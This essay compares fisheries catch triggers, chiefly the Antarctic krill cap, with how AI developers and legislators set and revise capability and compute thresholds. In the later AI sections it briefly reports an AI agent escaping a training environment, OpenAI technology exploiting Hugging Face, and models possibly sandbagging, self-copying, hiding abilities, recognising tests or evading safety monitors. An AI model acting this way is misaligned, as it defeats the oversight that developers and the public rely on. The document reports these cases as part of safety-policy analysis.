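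For the invented stock, suppose boats have been landing about 200 tonnes a year and managers set the trigger levels at 250, 400 and 600 tonnes. If the stock is healthy, all three are well below the maximum sustainable yield of 1,000 tonnes, so scientists have time to study the stock while catches are still safe. But if earlier fishing has reduced the stock to 500 tonnes, it produces only 190 tonnes a year, and boats could wipe it out by taking 240 tonnes a year without reaching the first level. Managers therefore need a second trigger, such as a fall in catch rates, to detect a shrinking stock, because triggers based only on catch detect a growing fishery.

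The Coral Sea Fishery, off northeastern Australia, has triggers for several groups of species. For the six main families that boats collect for aquariums, AFMA's *Coral Sea Fishery trigger report 2023-24* (2024) gives a first trigger level of 0.02% of the minimum estimated stock and a second of 0.04%. If divers' counts suggest at least 5 million fish of one family, the levels are 1,000 and 2,000 fish a year. Even the second level is only one fish in 2,500, so catching that many would not endanger the family as a whole even if the stock estimate were ten times too high.

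A trigger for a whole family can still leave heavy fishing on one part of it undetected. The Australian Government (2024) addressed this problem for corals by requiring AFMA, as a condition on the fishery, to change the first-level trigger for the family Acroporidae by 1 July 2024 so that boats could take no more than 15 tonnes from its main genus, *Acropora*, with 5 tonnes left for the rest.

Triggers can also become outdated when the fishery changes. The levels for the Coral Sea's line fishers were based on the past catch and effort of the trawl, trap and line fleets. In 2019 the government bought out the trap and trawl permits to make way for a marine park. According to AFMA's *Coral Sea Fishery 2024-25 Trigger Report* (2025), the remaining triggers are now highly sensitive and "no longer 'fit for purpose'". Many line permits are also unused, so catch and effort can jump for reasons unrelated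 to the number of fish. AFMA scheduled a review for 2026, seven years after the buyout.

### How krill got a limit of 620,000 tonnes

Antarctic krill are small crustaceans that penguins, seals and whales eat. CCAMLR manages the fishery under a separate Antarctic treaty, in force since 1982, according to *The governance of Antarctic krill* (2026). The krill fishery is therefore not evidence of how well states obey Annex II, but its main limit is a provisional number that has lasted for decades.

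In 1991, CCAMLR set a krill catch limit of 1.5 million tonnes a season for Area 48, the Atlantic sector of the Southern Ocean. Boats could have taken all of that from a few places where predators feed, so members agreed to set limits for smaller areas if the catch in three of the four subareas exceeded 620,000 tonnes. This figure was the sum of the largest catch each subarea had yielded in any one season. Because the subareas had their best seasons at different times, the sum was higher than the total catch had ever been. It was not based on the amount of krill in the sea. Later corrections to the catch records raised the sum to 676,303 tonnes, but members left the trigger at 620,000.

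At first, exceeding the figure obliged members to do more work, as with the lowest level in an Australian strategy. In 2007 they turned it into a cap. Under the current version of CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024), boats may take no more than 620,000 tonnes until the commission divides the full catch limit among smaller areas. Members must keep the measure under review, but they set no date for the division.

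The cap cost nobody anything for many years. In 2007 boats caught about 105,000 tonnes, a sixth of the trigger. The restriction that affected them came in 2009, when members adopted a second measure, 51-07, which gave each subarea a maximum share:

| Subarea | Share of the trigger | Maximum catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 48.1, Antarctic Peninsula | 25% | 155,000 |
| 48.2, South Orkney Islands | 45% | 279,000 |
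| 48.3, South Georgia | 45% | 279,000 |
| 48.4, South Sandwich Islands | 15% | 93,000 |

The shares add up to 130% to give boats some choice of where to fish, but the total catch could not exceed 620,000 tonnes. Boats took between 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes from Subarea 48.1 in every season from 2013 to 2024, so the limit there held catches down.

### What better data did to the krill limits

Scientists have revised the full catch limit for Area 48 several times while the trigger stayed the same:

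| Year | Full catch limit (million tonnes) | Basis | Trigger (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.5 | Yield model | 620,000 |
| 2000 | 4.0 | New survey, 56 million tonnes of krill | 620,000 |
| 2007 | 3.47 | New analysis of the same survey | 620,000 |
| 2010 | 5.61 | Further analysis, 60.3 million tonnes | 620,000 |

Each full limit is a harvest rate multiplied by an estimate of unfished biomass. According to CCAMLR (2026), scientists set the rate by projecting a simulated krill population over 20 years. They find the rate that gives spawning biomass a 10% chance of falling below 20% of its unfished level, and the rate that leaves 75% of the unfished biomass at the end of the median run. They use the lower of the two, which in 2010 was about 9.3% of the biomass.

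The full limit rose by 62% between 2007 and 2010, but this had no effect on boats because the trigger was already far below it. Later modelling suggested that the risk to the ecosystem could rise substantially if catches grew from the trigger towards 5.61 million tonnes. Scientists also noticed that krill numbers vary so much that the chance of falling below 20% may exceed 10% even without fishing. In that case, no catch could satisfy the method's first condition.

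The next revision was a stronger test of how managers respond to better data. In 2022 CCAMLR's scientists endorsed a new harvest rate for Subarea 48.1, based on 12 surveys of young krill, and described it as the first revision of the rate in several decades. The new rate, 3.38%, was little more than a third of the old one. But applying it to more recent biomass estimates gave a catch limit of 668,101 tonnes for the subarea, over four times the 155,000 tonnes then in force and more than the trigger for the whole of Area 48.

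The same data pointed to a much higher limit for Subarea 48.1. But if the new, lower rate held across Area 48, the full limit would fall from 5.61 million tonnes to about 2 million, based on the 2010 biomass estimate. Scientists calculated the rate for only one subarea, so nobody has shown that it holds across the whole area. Members still cite the 5.61 million tonnes as evidence that the trigger is cautious, without allowing for the lower rate.

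Many members accepted the 668,101 tonnes as based on the best available science. They disagreed about how to put it into effect, and CCAMLR never adopted it. The higher limit was part of a plan that members had endorsed in 2019 to replace the trigger. Under this plan, scientists would regularly update the biomass estimates, multiply them by a harvest rate from a population model, and divide the resulting catch by area and season so that boats took less where and when predators needed krill most. Raising the limit without dividing the catch this way would have removed the plan's main protection.

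### The lapse of 2024 and two early closures

The measure that divided the trigger among subareas had an expiry date. Members extended it by a year in 2021, 2022 and 2023 to allow more time for the new plan. In 2024 they tried but failed to agree on higher catch limits together with a marine protected area off the Antarctic Peninsula, and they also failed to extend the old measure. The subarea limits lapsed, while the cap of 620,000 tonnes, which had no expiry date, remained.

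Members disagree about who was responsible. Walters (2026) reports in *The krill crisis* that China and Russia blocked the renewal. At the 2025 meeting, Australia and the United States blamed one member without naming it. China replied that no delegation had requested the expiry, which followed automatically from the terms of the measure.

In the 2025 season, boats caught 359,266 tonnes in Subarea 48.1, more than twice as much as the year before. The total catch reached the trigger for the first time, and the fishery closed on 1 August, four months early. Norwegian and Chinese vessels took 89% of the catch. The final total of about 624,900 tonnes exceeded the cap by roughly a day and a half of fishing at July's pace. Vessels must report their catch for each five-day period within two days, which was quick enough to enforce a single cap.

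Voluntary restraint did not replace the lost limits. Some members recalled that the krill companies' association had promised to spread its catch as before but had not done so. Chile said its companies had left Subarea 48.1 once the total catch there reached 155,000 tonnes. Their departure made little difference, because Chilean boats took only about 4,200 tonnes from the subarea that season.

CCAMLR's scientific committee advised in 2025 that the trigger alone was not precautionary, because it allowed boats to concentrate in one place, and that members urgently needed to spread the catch. China disagreed, arguing that boats naturally gather where krill are, that sea ice and weather affect where they fish, and that the season's fishing had caused no ecological harm.

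China's argument has some merit for the krill stock as a whole. The 2022 calculation used a biomass of about 20 million tonnes. The 2025 catch in Subarea 48.1 was about 1.8% of that, well below the new harvest rate of 3.38%. The greater danger is that boats remove too much krill near a penguin colony while plenty remains elsewhere. In 2022 the scientific committee noted that nobody had yet evaluated the effects of larger, more concentrated catches. Without that evaluation, a lack of evidence of harm does little to show that such catches are safe.

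Members spent much of the October 2025 meeting trying to agree on a two-season interim measure. The drafts had much in common, including a higher limit for Subarea 48.1 and a division of the catch among smaller areas, but members could not agree whether to raise the overall trigger or close some areas to fishing. Many would have accepted the old subarea limits in the meantime, but China called them outdated and refused to restore them.

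The fishery reached the cap again on 12 August 2026. The Fish Site's *Antarctic krill fishery closes for 2026* (2026) reports that boats spread their effort across Subareas 48.1 and 48.2 that season and took nearly 90% of the Peninsula catch after 1 April, outside the penguin breeding season. Aker BioMarine, a Norwegian krill company, presented the closure as proof that the system worked. But the head of Aker's harvesting partner wanted CCAMLR's rules to require that catches be spread out, instead of leaving this to yearly changes in krill and in where boats go.

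The October 2026 meeting also ended without new krill measures, according to *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026). *The Tide Is Turning* (Eco News, 2026) reports that some of the main members agreed to hold further talks before the 2027 meeting. The 620,000-tonne figure is now 35 years old and has been a cap for 19 of those years.

### Why revisions stall

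A provisional number without a deadline can stay in force even when nobody defends it. According to the United States, every CCAMLR member agreed in 2025 that it did not want the existing situation to continue. But they had no deadline for choosing a replacement, and the trigger remained valid without a decision. ICES's "2 over 3" rule was also meant to be temporary, but it lasted nine years.

Consensus voting makes this much worse, because one objecting member can stop any change. It also encourages members to tie separate questions together. Chile and several others would accept a higher krill catch only with the protected area, which they feared they could not get on its own. China wanted to settle the catch first. Each side had a reasonable case, but together they blocked even the step most members supported, spreading the catch out again.

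Those who benefit from an existing limit have a reason to keep it. In New Zealand, the orange roughy industry could land more fish while high catch limits lasted. For krill, the largest fishing nations would gain from a higher trigger, but the members most concerned about conservation benefit from keeping the current one. Australia described the refusal to raise it as a sign that CCAMLR was working. A low provisional limit may last because it gives its supporters something to bargain with, even if they would accept a higher one on the right terms.

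Revision also takes money and staff. Setting a krill limit for each small area in summer and winter would require much closer monitoring than a single cap, and CCAMLR's secretariat would need more capacity. Scientists worked on Subarea 48.1 first because it has better data than the other three. Some members object to this order because currents carry krill between subareas, and they want one system for all of Area 48. One system would be more coherent, but the best-studied subarea would have to wait for the others.

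Requests for more science can have the same effect. In 2025 some members wanted concentrated fishing defined and its effects measured before they would accept that the catch needed to be spread out. Article 6(2) of the Fish Stocks Agreement rules out this reason for delay, but the agreement does not govern the krill fishery.

Missing data has also been a problem for the Fish Stocks Agreement. Its review conference, which met in 2006 and resumed in 2010, 2016 and 2023, has urged states to report their catch and fishing effort more fully and promptly. These recommendations are not binding, so a state can ignore them and keep its provisional reference points without penalty.

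### What has helped

The most important choice is what happens if nobody acts. Fisheries authorities have used several different defaults:

| Arrangement | Example | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | Krill trigger | The number stays |
| Expiry date | Krill limits for each subarea | The restriction disappears |
| Interim limit until a review | Coral Sea sea cucumbers | The low limit stays |
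| Automatic cut | ICES stocks with only catch records | The advised catch usually falls by 20% every three years |
| Fixed review date | Coral Sea aquarium species | The authority breaches a condition |

An expiry date forces members to discuss a measure, as it did for krill every year from 2021 to 2024. But it helps the stock only if the rule that applies after expiry is at least as strict. When the krill measure expired, boats gained the right to take the entire 620,000 tonnes from one subarea, so members who wanted fewer restrictions had little to lose if a meeting ended without agreement.

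Under the conditions for the Coral Sea, by contrast, AFMA had to introduce interim limits by 1 July 2024 and keep them until it had reviewed, updated and published its strategy. The limits were 12.3 tonnes for prickly redfish, 4 tonnes for surf redfish and 1 tonne for amberfish, all of which are sea cucumbers. Anyone who wanted a larger catch therefore had a reason to want a prompt review. AFMA published a new strategy in 2025. The Australian Government also gave AFMA until 30 January 2026 to review the aquarium strategy. A national government can impose such dates on its own agency, whereas CCAMLR's members would have to agree to them.

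Regular outside reviews could at least expose delays. CCAMLR began performance reviews in 2007 and 2016, and in 2025 the European Union offered to pay for a third. Members' concerns were mostly about its scope, priorities and cost. According to the EU, one member's opposition was enough to prevent the review. The original measure therefore needs to include a review cycle, so that members do not have to approve each review separately.

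Automatic cuts would have given the countries that fish for krill a strong reason to agree on how to divide the catch. If the krill trigger had fallen by 20% for each season without an agreement, it would have been 496,000 tonnes in 2025 and about 397,000 in 2026. But because decisions require consensus, members who preferred a smaller catch could have blocked an agreement and waited for the next cut.

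A better design would link the cut to a lack of data instead of a failure to agree. CCAMLR already does something similar for toothfish, with a 20% cut in areas where few tags are recaptured and catch rates are falling. For krill, members could agree in advance that a subarea's limit falls after three years without a survey and returns to the calculated value after the next one. Fishing companies could then stop the cuts by paying for a survey, and no country could prolong them by voting against a deal. Members would still have to agree on the formula once, which is probably easiest while catches are far below the limit, as krill catches were in 2007.

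## How AI capability thresholds are set and revised today

Developers of advanced AI also have to set limits on something they cannot yet measure well. They worry that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, break into well-defended computers or speed up AI research beyond human control. A capability threshold is a stated level of such ability that triggers an agreed response, such as stronger safeguards or a halt. Most thresholds are in policies that companies wrote for themselves and can revise. Legislators have mostly based thresholds on computing power instead, because it is easier to measure.

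### Thresholds for capability, compute and risk

OpenAI has a capability threshold for hacking that it calls Critical. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach it by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

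A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used in training a model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25. Developers can estimate a model's total before training starts, because it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. But the total doesn't measure what the finished model can do.

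A risk threshold limits the harm that remains likely once safeguards are in place. ICES, for example, accepts at most a 5% chance that a stock will fall below its biomass limit. AI companies rarely give a percentage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing a model. A very capable model with strong safeguards could meet that standard even if a weaker model without safeguards did not.

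### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic lists version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, as the current one. It has four thresholds:

- Models that can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- Models that can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- Models with enough access and independence that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe.
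- Models that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, above all in AI itself.

The threshold for AI research is the most nearly numerical. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration seems likely to follow.

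In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

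In July 2026 Anthropic clarified a case that this wording had left open. If other sources of progress slowed until they gave only a threefold gain a year, and AI tools raised that to ninefold, the tools would have doubled the rate of progress, but the overall pace would be the same as before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

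Anthropic expects the recommendations in its Responsible Scaling Policy to change significantly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list what changed, but it doesn't need approval from anyone outside the company.

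### Which way Anthropic has moved

The policy's changelog goes back to September 2023:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to copy itself and survive independently no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | Looser |
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI research | Stricter |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; the one for AI research split in two | Stricter |
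| February 2026 | The most demanding safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | Looser |
| May 2026 | New wording for novel weapons | Unclear |
| July 2026 | A steady overall pace does not count as dramatic acceleration | Narrower |

Anthropic set its threshold for self-copying so that some limit would be in place while it learned more about the threats. It later concluded that models at that level did not need the stronger safeguards, so it replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. The original threshold was provisional in the Fish Stocks Agreement's sense, except that nobody had promised to monitor or revise it on a schedule.

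In 2024 Anthropic also removed several numbers from its first policy, including a required sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, which was meant to ensure that a model set off a warning well before it became dangerous. Anthropic's reason was that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The treaty, by contrast, treats poor information as a reason to set a provisional number. Anthropic also replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six.

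The largest change came in February 2026, with version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3 separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

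Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it clearly leads in developing a model that crosses the AI research threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If several companies are close together and some of them are careless, the policy does not require Anthropic to stop, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause. This is probably the most likely situation and the one where a binding threshold would matter most.

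### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. The company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, the company must also do this during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. In May 2026, the company said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

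OpenAI reduced its four capability levels to two in April 2025, creating the current structure. High covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that could open new ones. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and into its ordinary usage rules. It had no finished thresholds for several other dangers, including models that deliberately underperform, copy themselves or undermine their safeguards, and was still working on threat models and advanced tests for them.

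Some existing thresholds lacked planned responses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, notes that the 2025 version had not yet specified the responses to Critical capabilities. The framework was also criticized for a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had this exception for competition ten months before Anthropic rewrote its own policy for a similar reason.

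Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It described its first framework, from May 2024, as exploratory and expected it to change significantly. The third version, from September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. Google DeepMind also uses "alert thresholds", test scores set below the critical level to give it time to respond before a model reaches that level.

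Meta's February 2025 framework started from outcomes. Staff described catastrophic scenarios and assessed how much a model would contribute to each. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario, Meta would stop development. If it would help significantly but would not be enough on its own, Meta would not release it. The word "uniquely" makes the first threshold depend on what else is available, so it can loosen without any change to the text once a competitor releases a model with the same ability.

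### When tests cannot settle the matter

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep the lower level of safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so the burden of proof was on those who wanted fewer safeguards. That month, the company had to decide which safeguards to apply to Claude Opus 4. The model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had improved, and the test results were no longer conclusive. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model.

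On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stronger ASL-3 protections and called the step "precautionary and provisional". The protections included tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block help with weapons. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the threat came mainly from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft by an employee. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic first had to apply it.

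The provisional protections have lasted. Version 3.4 promises to maintain or improve them for models that could help with known weapons.

Other companies soon made similar decisions. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. The next month, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early alert level for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and added precautions while it continued testing.

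The most disruptive case so far began on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor all of the model's tool use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports further steps on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

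OpenAI worked out much of this response after the warning. It was responding to Astra and to an earlier incident in which OpenAI technology had exploited Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It had to define new security requirements and move its research to safer environments while projects were on hold. It also promised to extend the *Preparedness Framework*. An earlier plan might have shortened the delay, though nobody could have predicted every weakness that the incident exposed.

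OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. That was 27 days after the first announcement. The threshold changed what OpenAI did, but OpenAI itself judged the model's abilities, chose the safeguards and decided when they were good enough.

In a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared that its AI research threshold had been met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold.

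The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has seen. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but no single model has, it is less clear whether the review requirement applies, and someone at Anthropic has to decide.

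Better tests may not remove this kind of uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that they may recognise tests more often than it expects, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Unlike fish in a survey, a model could behave differently because it knows it is being tested.

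### Numbers in law

The EU and California both start with a number for training compute and provide a way to change it:

| | EU AI Act | California's frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Number | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Effect | The model is presumed to pose systemic risk | The model counts as a frontier model |
| Who can change it | The European Commission | The state legislature |
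| Review | When technology changes | Yearly recommendations, starting by 1 January 2027 |

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Models above the 10^25 figure are presumed to have systemic risk, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure as having systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users.

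Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. This is much faster than passing a new law. But the Act sets no date by which the Commission must reconsider the number, so 10^25 stays in force if the Commission does nothing.

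California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but the department cannot make the changes itself. The law fixes the compute threshold but lets each company write its own capability thresholds. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they define and assess these capability thresholds. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish their reasons within 30 days of a material change.

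Because of these laws, OpenAI now has two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties and depends on the laws' compute thresholds, while the *Preparedness Framework* does not.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic, a company that California regulates, provided evidence that the state's threshold of 10^26 operations is too high. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. It expects the lower figure to affect it more than most of its competitors because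 it believes it trains more efficiently.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about two years of progress.

The disclosure also matters for treaties that would limit AI by monitoring large computing centres. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning and worries that dangerous models may soon need too little computing power for anyone to detect. A commenter cautions that "most" models could still leave out the strongest ones. Even so, a threshold that misses most of a leading company's new models is a poor guide to which of them need attention.

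### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another number, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Before a model learns to hold conversations or write code, developers train it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining. For each token, they record the probability, p, that the model gave to the one that actually came next:

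loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better predictions lower both figures.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants developers to promise not to cross shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. Developers would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. According to the article, OpenAI published its own perplexity scores, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to less than 0.8 for its newest models. Perplexity cannot be below 1, so these figures must be losses.

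On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned this into a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers must show they have enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

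The proposal describes how to revise the first limit, but nobody has yet chosen its value. The proposal also does not name anyone to check compliance or set a consequence for breaking the rules. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. It reports that another pause in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, came "at a real competitive cost".

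Setting a first threshold for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would be hard because nobody knows which values correspond to which dangers. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Scores are also difficult to compare between companies because they depend on how each company divides text into tokens and which text it uses for the test. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models, nevertheless considers perplexity a natural measure to track and to build limits around.

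### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the losses of the company's own models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a large share of what models can do.

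OpenAI's own models show how much this matters. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the scores that Kaplan gave them on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

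If companies had agreed never to build a model with a loss below 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A low loss therefore shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a model with a high loss may still be dangerous.

A cap on pretraining could also change how companies train. Kaplan expects it would push them towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Companies would then comply with the cap while the danger moved to reinforcement learning, which the cap does not cover.

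These are strong objections to using loss alone, though Pachocki had already asked for "other measurements". Kaplan's alternative uses three: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check figures for models that the public cannot use. The plan covers more of the danger than perplexity does, but the estimate of acceleration would be hard to standardise, since Anthropic has already had to reword its own acceleration threshold twice in 2026.

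Kaplan links the plan to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it internally for AI research. A waiting period is easier to check than a capability score because it depends on a date. Anthropic has also slowed down without an agreed limit. In late November it delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, and on 30 November Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

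## Whether AI thresholds can follow the same procedure

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of fisheries reference points with AI thresholds, and no specialist in either field has checked the one made here. The fisheries procedure starts with a duty to set a number. Managers then find a first value, test the rule that uses it, monitor the fishery and revise the value. Some of these steps need only political agreement, but others need data that AI developers and governments do not yet have.

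### The duty to set a number and agree on a response

Governments could copy paragraph 6 of Annex II almost word for word, because they can require someone to set a capability threshold without knowing which level is dangerous. So far they have mostly accepted promises from companies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed to "set out thresholds" at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). The companies could define these thresholds by capability, risk, safeguards or other factors, and did not have to use numbers.

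*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which developers whose training exceeded a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable.

Parties to the Fish Stocks Agreement must also agree beforehand on what they will do when a stock reaches a reference point. AI experts agree less about how to respond when a model passes a threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. Most thought that a company should publicly disclose when a model passes a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do. Yet a response can be settled before the right threshold is known, because a rule such as stopping training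 until inspectors accept the safeguards can apply whatever the threshold is.

### Finding a first value

A borrowed value has to come from a case whose outcome is known. Fisheries scientists have hundreds of assessed stocks to draw on, including many overfished ones. AI developers have tested many models, but they have few measured cases in which a model of known ability caused severe harm. They can use an earlier model's results to help predict how a new one will score, but not to determine the score at which severe harm begins.

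Governments might borrow risk limits from other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have one such failure in 20 years. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

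These figures specify how much risk people will accept, but not how capable a model can be before it exceeds that risk. A post on the OECD's AI site, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describes a discussion between AI specialists and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries, and includes the heading "Beware the analogy".

Koessler and colleagues suggest deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the ways a model could cause harm and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would become too high.

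Suppose a government accepts at most a 1% chance a year that anyone succeeds in a biological attack, and it expects 20 attempts a year. Each attempt can then have a success rate of about 0.05%. If the rate without AI is 0.01%, a model may raise it fivefold. But the answer depends heavily on the number of attempts:

| Attempts per year | Acceptable success rate | Permitted increase due to AI |
|---|---|---|
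| 2 | 0.5% | Fiftyfold |
| 20 | 0.05% | Fivefold |
| 200 | 0.005% | None; the risk is already about 2% without AI |

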